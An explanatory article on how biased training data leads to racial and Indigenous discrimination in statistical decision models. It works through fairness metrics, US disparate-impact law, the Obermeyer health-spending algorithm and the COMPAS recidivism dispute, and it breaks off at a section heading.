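# Racial and Indigenous discrimination from biased training data, and the statistical remedies

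## How unequal records become unequal decisions

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of an automated system to perform worse, or produce worse outcomes, for some groups of people than for others. Abeba Birhane explains in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that it can arise at any stage, from framing the problem to using the finished product. One form is racial and Indigenous discrimination from biased training data. An organisation fits a statistical model to past records about people, then uses the model to make decisions about new people. If the records reflect the effects of discrimination, or describe a minority less accurately than the majority, the new decisions can repeat the old inequality even when nobody intends it.

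Lenders, hospitals, courts, prisons, tax offices and welfare agencies use such models. Statistical remedies change the records, how the model is fitted, or how its scores are used. Which remedy can work depends on how the inequality got into the data.

### From records to decisions

A bank that wants a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan might start with records of, say, 50,000 past loans that have ended. From these it chooses features, the pieces of information about each borrower that the model will use, such as income, years in the current job and number of missed payments. It also chooses a label, the recorded outcome that the model will predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted within two years.

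Next comes fitting. In logistic regression, a common method, the model multiplies each feature x by a weight w, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ))

A computer adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the recorded labels as closely as possible. Developers usually hold back some records so they can test the model on people whose data wasn't used to fit it.

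When a new applicant arrives, the model converts her features into a score, for example a 20% risk of default. The bank compares the score with a threshold and refuses anyone above it. In other settings, a judge or caseworker sees the score and decides. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes most automated decision systems as following the same steps. They use known features to predict a label that is still unknown when the decision must be made, then apply a threshold to the prediction to reach a decision.

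Fitting a model selects the weights that best reproduce the records, including their errors, without checking whether the labels are accurate. The model's decisions then shape the next batch of records, because if a bank refuses someone a loan, that person never builds a history of repaying the bank.

### Where inequality enters the data

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that the phrase "biased data" is too vague to guide a repair. It gives a hypothetical example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, so she collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts the suitability of job candidates from human ratings, and it underrates women. He adds ratings of many more women, but the model doesn't improve because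 the ratings themselves are biased.

Organisations often cannot record the outcome they care about, so they use a proxy as the label: arrest in place of crime, a prescription for pain medication in place of pain, or grades in place of success as a student. Purely random error in the proxy does limited damage because, with enough data, the model's weights settle near their correct values. The damage is greater when the gap between the proxy and the true outcome differs between groups.

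A related fault arises when an organisation records an outcome more often for some groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of factory workers who are supervised unusually closely. Supervisors catch more of their mistakes, so the workers look careless in the records, and management watches them even more closely.

Features can have similar problems. If one group's incomes or medical histories contain more errors, those features are less useful for telling its members apart. Their scores bunch around an average, so the safest borrowers in the group score little better than the rest. A feature can also mean different things in different groups. Suresh and Guttag cite HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, whose levels differ in complicated ways by ethnicity and sex. A model that applies the same weights to everyone may then predict poorly for every group, or well only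 for the majority.

Some people are missing from the data. Smartphone data leave out many older and poorer people. In ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Even a proportional sample contains few examples of a small group, which matters for Indigenous peoples who make up a small share of a national population. Other people appear in the data without an outcome, a problem called selective labels. A bank, for example, sees repayment only from applicants to whom it lent. An organisation may also apply a model to a population absent from its training data, as when a developer fits a model in Boston and a customer uses it in Indianapolis.

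Some of these faults do more harm than others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared several of them by deliberately damaging data. They used seven datasets in eight set-ups, each with an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In one series of tests they deleted a share of the disadvantaged group's training records, up to all of them. In another they kept the records but changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested the models on unaltered records, calculated the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model classified correctly in each group, and took the difference between the two shares.

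Deleting records had surprisingly little effect on the gap between groups. Removing every record of the disadvantaged racial group changed the gap from 0.17 to 0.16 in data on reoffending and left it at 0.05 in data on employment. The gap widened significantly in only two of the eight set-ups, both comparing men and women. False labels widened the gap far more. Changing all the favourable labels increased the gap between racial groups from 0.33 to 0.67 in data on violent crime, and the gap between the sexes from 0.01 to 0.48 in a set of chest images. The reoffending and employment data were exceptions, where the gap did not change significantly.

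The researchers also changed just 20% of the favourable labels and tested whether the disadvantaged group would do better if it were left out of the training data. The gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight set-ups, but in five of those six the difference was smaller than its own standard deviation, so this is weak evidence for leaving a group out. The test also kept any bias in the original labels, because its "untouched" records were only random samples of the original datasets. Leaving a group out probably does little harm only where the same features predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone.

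### Historical bias and measurement bias

Measurement bias is a systematic gap between the recorded data and the truth that is larger for some groups than for others. Suppose that 10% of people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a certain offence in a year. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest 40% of its offenders, but they arrest only 20% of offenders in the second. The arrest rates are then 4% and 2%, and a model that uses arrest as its label will rate residents of the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both neighbourhoods offend at the same rate.

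Historical bias is an accurately recorded difference between groups that past injustice helped to cause. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), for example, the US Supreme Court considered a North Carolina employer that required a high-school diploma for certain jobs. In that state, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school, according to figures repeated in *Disparate Impact*, by the legal advocacy group Public Justice. Black men had grown up under segregated schooling, which helped to cause the gap. The diploma records were accurate, so a more careful survey would have found much the same difference.

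Better data can therefore correct measurement bias but not historical bias. For the two neighbourhoods, a researcher could look for a measure of offending that does not depend on patrols, such as a confidential survey. More arrest records would not help, because the same unequal policing would produce them. Suresh and Guttag formalise this by separating the function that selects people for the data from the functions that convert each person's real characteristics into recorded features and labels. Collecting more records changes only the selection. In the Griggs example, even a perfect measure leaves the gap in place, and someone has to decide whether the gap should count against an applicant. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly distinguishes bias that analysts can often reduce by cleaning the data from bias that requires a structural, and so politically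 contested, remedy.

Records often reflect both biased measurement and real differences caused by inequality. Heavy patrols can inflate the arrest rate of a neighbourhood where poverty and past exclusion have also raised the true crime rate. An analyst who corrects for the patrols will still find a difference in crime between that neighbourhood and others.

Writers often attribute historical bias to structural racism, meaning racial disadvantage that laws, institutions and customs produce and sustain, whether or not anyone intends it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How does structural racism impact on data and AI?* (2021) gives two definitions. The narrower, from the Oxford and Cambridge dictionaries, covers laws, rules and official policies that give some people a continued unfair advantage and treat others harmfully because of race. The wider, from the Aspen Institute, a US policy organisation,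 also includes history and culture. Under this definition, structural racism is a feature of the systems everyone lives in, and people can take part in it without knowing.

A government-appointed commission on race treated bias in AI mainly as a technical matter and argued that an imperfect automated system may still be better than a human one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that almost all automated systems inherit unequal practices of data collection. Some minorities go "unseen" in official data, while others are "overseen" by agencies that monitor them too closely. This reply does not establish whether the automated or the human system is worse in a given case, which requires measuring the errors of both.

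### Why removing race is not enough

A race-blind model, which does not use race or Indigenous status as a feature, often does little to prevent unequal decisions, because other features carry much of the same information. Suppose a bank's records overstate defaults in one racial group, most of whose members live in three postcodes. A model with race as a feature would rate members of that group as riskier. Without race, the fitting procedure assigns most of that added risk to the three postcodes, because this still brings the predictions closer to the records. The bank then refuses many of the same people, along with some of their neighbours from other groups.

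Ceccon and colleagues measured how much racial information remains in the other features by training a second model to predict a person's group from all of them. They calculated the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For race, the AUC was 0.68 in the employment data, 0.69 in the reoffending data and 0.98 in the violent crime data. Other features predicted race poorly in the first two datasets, which helps to explain why those datasets were exceptions in the tests of false labels and showed little damage.

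Developers can also remove features correlated with race, which weakened the effect of false labels in the same experiments. But a feature such as income may both correlate with race and help predict repayment, so removing it can discard useful information. Leaving race out of a model can even hurt a minority when a feature means different things in different groups, as HbA1c does, because the model cannot weight the feature differently for each group.

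### Three families of fairness metric

Researchers test whether a model treats groups unequally with fairness metrics, most of which fall into three families. We can compute all three from a small invented example. A bank scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and gives each applicant a default risk of either 20% or 60%. It normally refuses applicants at 60%, but as an experiment it lends to everyone to see who defaults.

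| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 20%, repaid | 640 | 400 |
| Score 20%, defaulted | 160 | 100 |
| Score 60%, repaid | 80 | 200 |
| Score 60%, defaulted | 120 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 280/1,000 or 28% in group A and 40% in group B.

Equal selection rates, also called statistical parity or demographic parity, require the same share of each group to receive the favourable decision:

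P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The model approves 800 of 1,000 loan applicants in group A (80%) and 500 of 1,000 in group B (50%). It fails a test that compares the two approval rates, but that test doesn't account for who would have repaid.

Equal error rates bring in the outcome. The false positive rate is the share wrongly flagged among people who do not have the outcome, here the share of repayers whom the bank would refuse:

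P(refused | repaid) = refused repayers / all repayers

The false positive rate, the share of repayers whom the bank would refuse, is 80/720 or 11% in group A and 200/600 or 33% in group B. A person who would repay is therefore three times as likely to be refused in group B as in group A. The false negative rate, the share of defaulters whom the bank would approve, is 160/280 or 57% in group A and 100/400 or 25% in group B. Equalized odds, a fairness standard, requires both rates to match across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker standard, requires only that people who deserve the favourable decision have the same chance of getting it.

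Calibration starts from the score. A score is calibrated for a group if people in it with a 20% score have the outcome 20% of the time, and likewise at every other score:

P(default | score = s, group) = s

In group A, 160 of the 800 people with a predicted risk of 20% defaulted, as did 120 of the 200 with a predicted risk of 60%. In group B, the figures are 100 of 500 and 300 of 500. The default rates are 20% and 60% in both groups, so the model passes. The false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who did not default, is also equal, at 40% in each group (80/200 and 200/500).

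The model therefore passes one test and fails two. Researchers proved during the dispute over the COMPAS recidivism score that calibration and equal error rates generally conflict when base rates differ, so the result is not peculiar to these numbers. The bank could also meet a metric without helping anyone, by refusing 300 more people in group A to equalise its selection rates. Birhane reports the complaint that fairness methods in general often reach equality by making the better-off group worse off, and that some researchers now propose "levelling up" instead, with a guaranteed minimum for the worse-off group.

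All these metrics are calculated from the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 300 people in group B with a 60% score and a recorded default had repaid, but the bank had lost track of their payments. The true default rate at that score is then 200/500, or 40%, so the score is badly calibrated for group B, and the true false positive rate is 300/700, or 43%. An auditor with only the bank's records would still calculate a 60% default rate and a 33% false positive rate, and would report perfect calibration.

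False positive rates also depend on the recorded group being correct. If a clerk had listed 100 of the refused repayers from group B under group A in the original table, the rates would be 180/820 (22%) for group A and 100/500 (20%) for group B. The audit would no longer show the threefold gap, even though the bank's decisions had not changed.

Error rates are also hard to measure in small groups. If an audit covers only 20 repayers from an Indigenous community, one more refusal raises the false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, found that standard audits often flag random differences in small groups and miss real ones in larger groups. He replaces the single figure with a statistical test suited to the group's size, which also identifies groups too small for any conclusion.

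Developers can try to improve these metrics by reweighting the training records before fitting the model, adding a fairness requirement to the fitting, or leaving the model unchanged and setting different thresholds for different groups. All three methods use the recorded label as their target, unless someone has corrected the label first.

### Race and Indigenous status as recorded categories

Race is a social category, and governments have drawn its boundaries differently over time. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) traces the changes in the United States. Interviewers decided a person's race until the 1960 census, when people began to classify themselves. In 1977 a federal directive set five groups for government records: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic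 whites, and Hispanics. A revision in 1997 gave Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders their own category, made Hispanic origin an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people report more than one race.

Legal membership in a Native American tribe, and certain land claims that come with it, can depend on blood quantum, the fraction of a person's ancestry that is Indigenous. Hanna and colleagues describe blood quantum as a legacy of settler colonialism. Someone may identify as Native American and live in a Native community without meeting a tribe's legal test.

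Racial categories in a dataset can be self-reported, assigned by an official or inferred, for example from names and addresses. These methods can classify the same person differently. Hanna and colleagues cite health research in which people's own classification differed from their medical records, interviewers' judgements or death certificates. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, who studies imprisonment in Wisconsin, told them that a person's recorded race can change between records within a single jurisdiction. The journalists who obtained the Florida data behind the COMPAS dispute did not know how the county had classified defendants by race.

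No single measure of race is right for every purpose. Hanna and colleagues recommend observed race, the race others take a person to be, for studying discrimination by police or landlords, because they act on what they see. For studying rates of disease, they suggest the category people tick on a form. Using the wrong measure for the purpose can make a disparity look smaller than it is. Very broad categories also hide differences, and the Ada Lovelace Institute criticises the British label "BAME" (Black, Asian and minority ethnic) for treating many distinct communities as one.

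Hanna and colleagues object to treating race as a fixed personal attribute, because this draws attention away from the institutions that attach consequences to race. They do not want researchers to stop recording race, since nobody could measure unequal treatment without those records.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two main theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a rule that is neutral on its face affects groups unequally without justification, whatever the intention behind it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, give the example of an employer who hires nobody with an arrest record, when this policy disproportionately excludes people from disadvantaged racial groups and does little for the business.

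Disparate impact entered the law through Griggs, in which the Supreme Court held that the power company's requirements kept out Black applicants and were not significantly related to job performance. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) describes the test courts now apply. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and prove that it causes a substantial unequal effect. The defendant must then justify the practice. In employment, this means proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory practice that would meet the same need.

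Under a federal employment guideline, an effect generally counts as substantial when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The invented bank's ratio is 50/80, or 62.5%. But a statistical gap alone does not establish liability, and the bank could defend its model as a sound predictor of default.

The two theories can conflict when an organisation tries to repair a model. A race-blind model may have a disparate impact, but setting a separate threshold for each race as a remedy uses race openly and exposes the organisation to a claim of disparate treatment. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict after a public employer threw out a promotion exam because of its effect on Black and Hispanic candidates. White candidates who had passed the exam sued and won. The Court held that an employer may take such a step only with "a strong basis in evidence" that the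 exam's disparate impact was unjustified.

Whether disparate impact applies depends on the statute. Courts and agencies have applied it to employment, housing and lending. It does not apply to constitutional claims, which require intentional discrimination, or to private suits under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers federally funded programmes, including many in health care.

Federal enforcement has shrunk since 2025, when an executive order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees consumer lending, stopped using the disparate-impact theory under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). In June the Justice Department declared the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment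 unconstitutional, saying they pressed employers to discriminate by race. That opinion doesn't change the employment statute or court precedents, and workers can still sue, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate-Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional*. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the lending rule in court. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

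## Medical need predicted from past spending

Many US hospitals run care-management programmes for patients with complex health needs. The programmes provide dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment, so that a worsening condition is less likely to end in an emergency. They are expensive, and hospitals rely on commercial algorithms to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

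Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, and it accurately predicted spending on a patient's care, as its developer had trained it to do. But hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

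### How the score selected patients

The algorithm's features were age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, all taken from a year of insurance claims. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, the primary care doctor received information from the patient's records and a prompt to consider enrolment.

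Spending was a reasonable label in several ways. Insurers already record it for every patient, whereas no single number captures health, and sicker people usually cost more to treat. The programmes aimed partly to reduce costs, and the patients with the highest future costs seemed to offer the largest savings. Most of the industry also used spending as the label. The Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

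Obermeyer and colleagues doubted that total spending was a suitable measure even for the financial aim. Care management helps to prevent crises that put people in hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home, and it does not reduce costs overall. They kept another of the hospitals' assumptions, that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from a place in the programme. Testing that would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme.

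### Equal scores, unequal health

The researchers used a large academic hospital's records from 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients. All the patients had insurance and had reported their own race. The researchers had the commercial algorithm's features, label and scores, which outsiders can rarely examine, as well as the patients' later medical records.

They tested the score's calibration by comparing the average outcomes of Black and white patients with the same score. The score was nearly calibrated for spending. At the median score, care for Black patients cost an average of $5,147 in the following year, and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

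The algorithm failed when tested against health, because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, which the researchers estimated would mean a 7.6% difference in death rates. Their HbA1c was 0.6 percentage points higher, which implied a 30% difference in death rates. The second estimate is less secure, because HbA1c can differ between ethnic groups even when their diabetes is equally severe.

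The researchers simulated a correction to estimate how many places Black patients were losing. They swapped healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The 46.5% figure came from the swaps, not from a model. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded during the year that the algorithm was predicting, which nobody could have known in advance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the rise to 46.5% to a change of label, but when the researchers retrained models on other labels, the share rose by much less.

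*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found a similar bias in models that predict high medical expenses from a nationally representative US survey. Black and white people in the top tenth of predicted expenses differed in health, and simple methods for reducing bias narrowed the difference.

### Two equally sick patients

Suppose Anna and Brenda each have four chronic conditions of the same severity. Anna lives near a hospital and gets all the care her doctors recommend, which costs $3,000 per condition, or $12,000 a year. Brenda works shifts and lives two bus rides from the nearest specialist, so she misses appointments and puts off tests. Her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000 a year.

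The algorithm uses last year's claims to predict that Anna's care will cost $12,000 over the next year and Brenda's will cost $8,000. Both predictions are exactly right. If the hospital enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $12,000, Anna gets a place and Brenda does not.

Now suppose that everyone in group A has Anna's access to care and everyone in group B has Brenda's. Spending C equals the number of conditions H multiplied by the spending per condition a:

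C = a × H

A patient who scores $12,000 therefore has 12,000/3,000 = 4 conditions if they are in group A and 12,000/2,000 = 6 if they are in group B. People in both groups who score $12,000 go on to cost $12,000, so the score is perfectly calibrated for spending. But it is biased for illness, because people in group B need two more conditions to reach the same score. Predicting spending more accurately cannot help Brenda, because the score already predicts it perfectly.

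The hospital's records show the same pattern. Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than white patients on average (1.90 against 1.20) but only 12% more spending ($8,442 against $7,540). Among patients with the same number of conditions, annual spending was $1,801 lower for Black patients. The difference was still $1,144 after the researchers adjusted for which conditions each patient had. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

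Insurance had not removed the barriers to care. Obermeyer and colleagues mention transport, the demands of work and childcare, patients' distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudices. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

The insurers' records of spending could be correct to the dollar and still cause this bias. Developers run a similar risk when they use arrests to measure crime, or a child's removal from the family to measure harm.

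### Changing the label

The researchers next trained three models on the hospital's data. They used the same method each time, left out race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the sample and tested it on the rest.

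The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores. It gives their share of all costs and conditions in the test sample, and the percentage of them who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

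Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying expensive patients, better at identifying sick ones, and about as good at identifying those with avoidable costs. A hospital could defend using total costs, avoidable costs or chronic conditions to predict who would benefit, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice how much the choice affected Black patients.

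Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could see the patients' records, so they could have compensated for the original score, but they did so very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%, and selecting by predicted health alone, ignoring the original score, would have given 29.2%.

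The researchers completed this analysis before contacting the manufacturer, which then repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

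This trial rescored existing records, so it could not show whether the new label improved anyone's health. Some reduction in measured bias was likely from the start, because the index included health and the test counted chronic conditions. Still, the size of the reduction shows that a developer can remove much of this bias by changing the label, without a new fitting method. This remedy carries less legal risk than separate thresholds for each race, since the model still does not use race and the same threshold applies to every patient.

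### Diagnoses also depend on access

A label based on diagnoses brings back part of the original problem, because doctors can diagnose only the patients they see. Suppose Brenda's doctor has found three of her four conditions. A model that perfectly predicts diagnoses gives her a score of 3 and Anna a score of 4. Brenda's score is 75% of Anna's, up from 67% when the label was spending, although the two women are equally sick. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) recommends the number of chronic diseases as an alternative to cost, but warns that diagnosis codes exist mainly for billing and can misclassify a patient's illness.

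*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses diabetes to illustrate the problem. The example model uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with the disease. Its scores understate the risk of diabetes in every group, most severely for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. A clinic that used them to choose whom to screen would miss people in all groups, but more in those three. Laboratory results already in the records only partly solve this, because patients have to visit a clinic to be tested. A hospital could get a better label by testing a random sample of its patients, including those who seldom come in.

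Some developers have only spending to use as a label. In the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer and his co-authors argue that a model trained on a biased proxy will be biased whatever features it uses. They advise developers to focus on the label. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes this advice.

The choice of features can still make the bias larger or smaller. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the care-management case and compared how well simple and complex models trained on spending identified people who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year. Leaving out some features could make the predictions more accurate and more equitable. For example, among people with the same illnesses, those with more past specialist visits may have easier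 access to specialists. Including the number of visits would then improve the prediction of spending but make the score a worse guide to illness.

Even a perfect label would not bring people into a clinic they distrust. *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias* (Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which deaths that people blame on poor care reduce trust. Fewer people then seek screening, which leaves less data for training diagnostic models. The researchers concluded that better algorithms alone would do little for some groups. Some of their assumptions, including how long communities remember such deaths, came from discussions among a few volunteers, so the simulation illustrates a possible mechanism but does not measure its strength.

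Indigenous patients face the same risk wherever they receive less care than their illnesses require, for example because they live far from a specialist. If a Native American patient also gets some of her care at a tribal clinic that does not bill her insurer, her insurance claims will understate both her spending and her diagnoses. Predicting diagnoses instead of spending may therefore leave much of the error in place. The main comparison in the 2019 study covers only Black and white patients, so it does not measure the error for Indigenous patients.

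### Pulse oximeters

A feature can also make a patient look healthier than she is. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from the light that gets through. Skin pigment affects the measurement, and the devices tend to overstate oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

Suppose two patients both have a true blood oxygen level of 87%, but a pulse oximeter shows 88% for the patient with lighter skin and 92% for the patient with darker skin. A model that recommends treatment below 90% will miss the second patient. Training the model on a more accurate label, such as survival, would not correct the reading, and a race-blind model cannot adjust it by group. The more direct remedy is a better device, or a blood test when the reading is in doubt.

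### US rules on clinical algorithms

The care-management algorithm had not broken any regulator's rule in 2019, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a rule with a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). It did so under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes. Hospitals, other providers and health insurers must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI or simpler tools in care, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*.

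A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025, but only those concerning gender identity. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against racial discrimination.

The following month HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations for federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Patients already could not bring disparate-impact suits under Title VI, so they now have effectively no recourse under that law, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers. The change applies only to Title VI and does not repeal the duty under Section 1557. It is unclear how strictly HHS will apply that duty to a hospital that bought a biased score without intending to discriminate.

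Hospitals are also losing a source of information about the predictive tools they buy. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they offer, including its intended population, the data behind it, its known limits and how it was validated, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified record systems. These disclosures could help a hospital find out whether a developer had tested a score against illness or only against spending.

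In October 2026 ONC, the HHS office that runs the certification programme, issued a final rule that removes these disclosures, often called AI "model cards", as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect in stages between late December 2026 and January 1, 2027. When it proposed the changes, ONC said the certification requirements it planned to cut were already well established in the market, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation.

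It is hard for outsiders to tell how many health systems have changed their labels since 2019. Obermeyer and colleagues planned to work with the manufacturer on health-based labels for a later version of its product, and hoped other companies would follow. But most such algorithms are proprietary, and a patient who does not get a place usually cannot check whether her score predicted her illness or her medical costs.

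## Recidivism scores trained on arrests: COMPAS

Courts in several US states use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial, how long a sentence should be, or when to grant parole. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the company Northpointe, now called equivant, created in 1998. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score indicated the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

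Both sides had their figures right, and researchers soon proved that a score can rarely pass both tests. That proof doesn't fully settle the dispute, because both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, which depend on the actions of the police as well as those of defendants.

### How the score works

In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The software separately scores their risk of committing any new offence, committing a violent offence and missing a court date, each from 1 to 10. It does not use race as an input. Scores of 1 to 4 are labelled low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

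The COMPAS formula is a trade secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to a linear regression, a much simpler method than the term "AI" suggests. According to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of the 137 questionnaire items record a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Critics have often described all 137 as inputs to the score.

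The scores have moderate predictive power. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, that found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also found that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing if they also receive warnings about its limitations.

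### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County Sheriff's Office and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the journalists matched these people to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the results for the Black and white defendants they could follow for long enough.

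| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The false positive rate was 45% (805/1,795) for Black defendants and 23% (349/1,488) for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore erred towards severity for Black defendants and leniency for white defendants.

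Northpointe instead compared defendants who had received a medium or high score. Among them, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so a judge could infer nearly the same risk of a new arrest from such a score for either group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed from the same data that the score was approximately calibrated for both groups.

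Differences in age and criminal record explained only part of the gap in false positives. Chouldechova found that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of scoring above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

The data support almost no conclusions about Native American defendants. ProPublica's regression gave them higher odds of a medium or high score than otherwise similar white defendants, but the margin of error runs from slightly lower odds to about 18 times the odds. Canada's prison service faced a related challenge over risk tools it used on Indigenous prisoners.

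ProPublica also made a mistake in preparing its data. It dropped people without a new arrest if it could not follow them for two years, but did not apply the same cutoff to people who were rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that this inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated within one outcome group and so depends little on the number of reoffenders. The correction does change the 63% and 59% on which Northpointe's argument relied.

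### Why the two tests conflict

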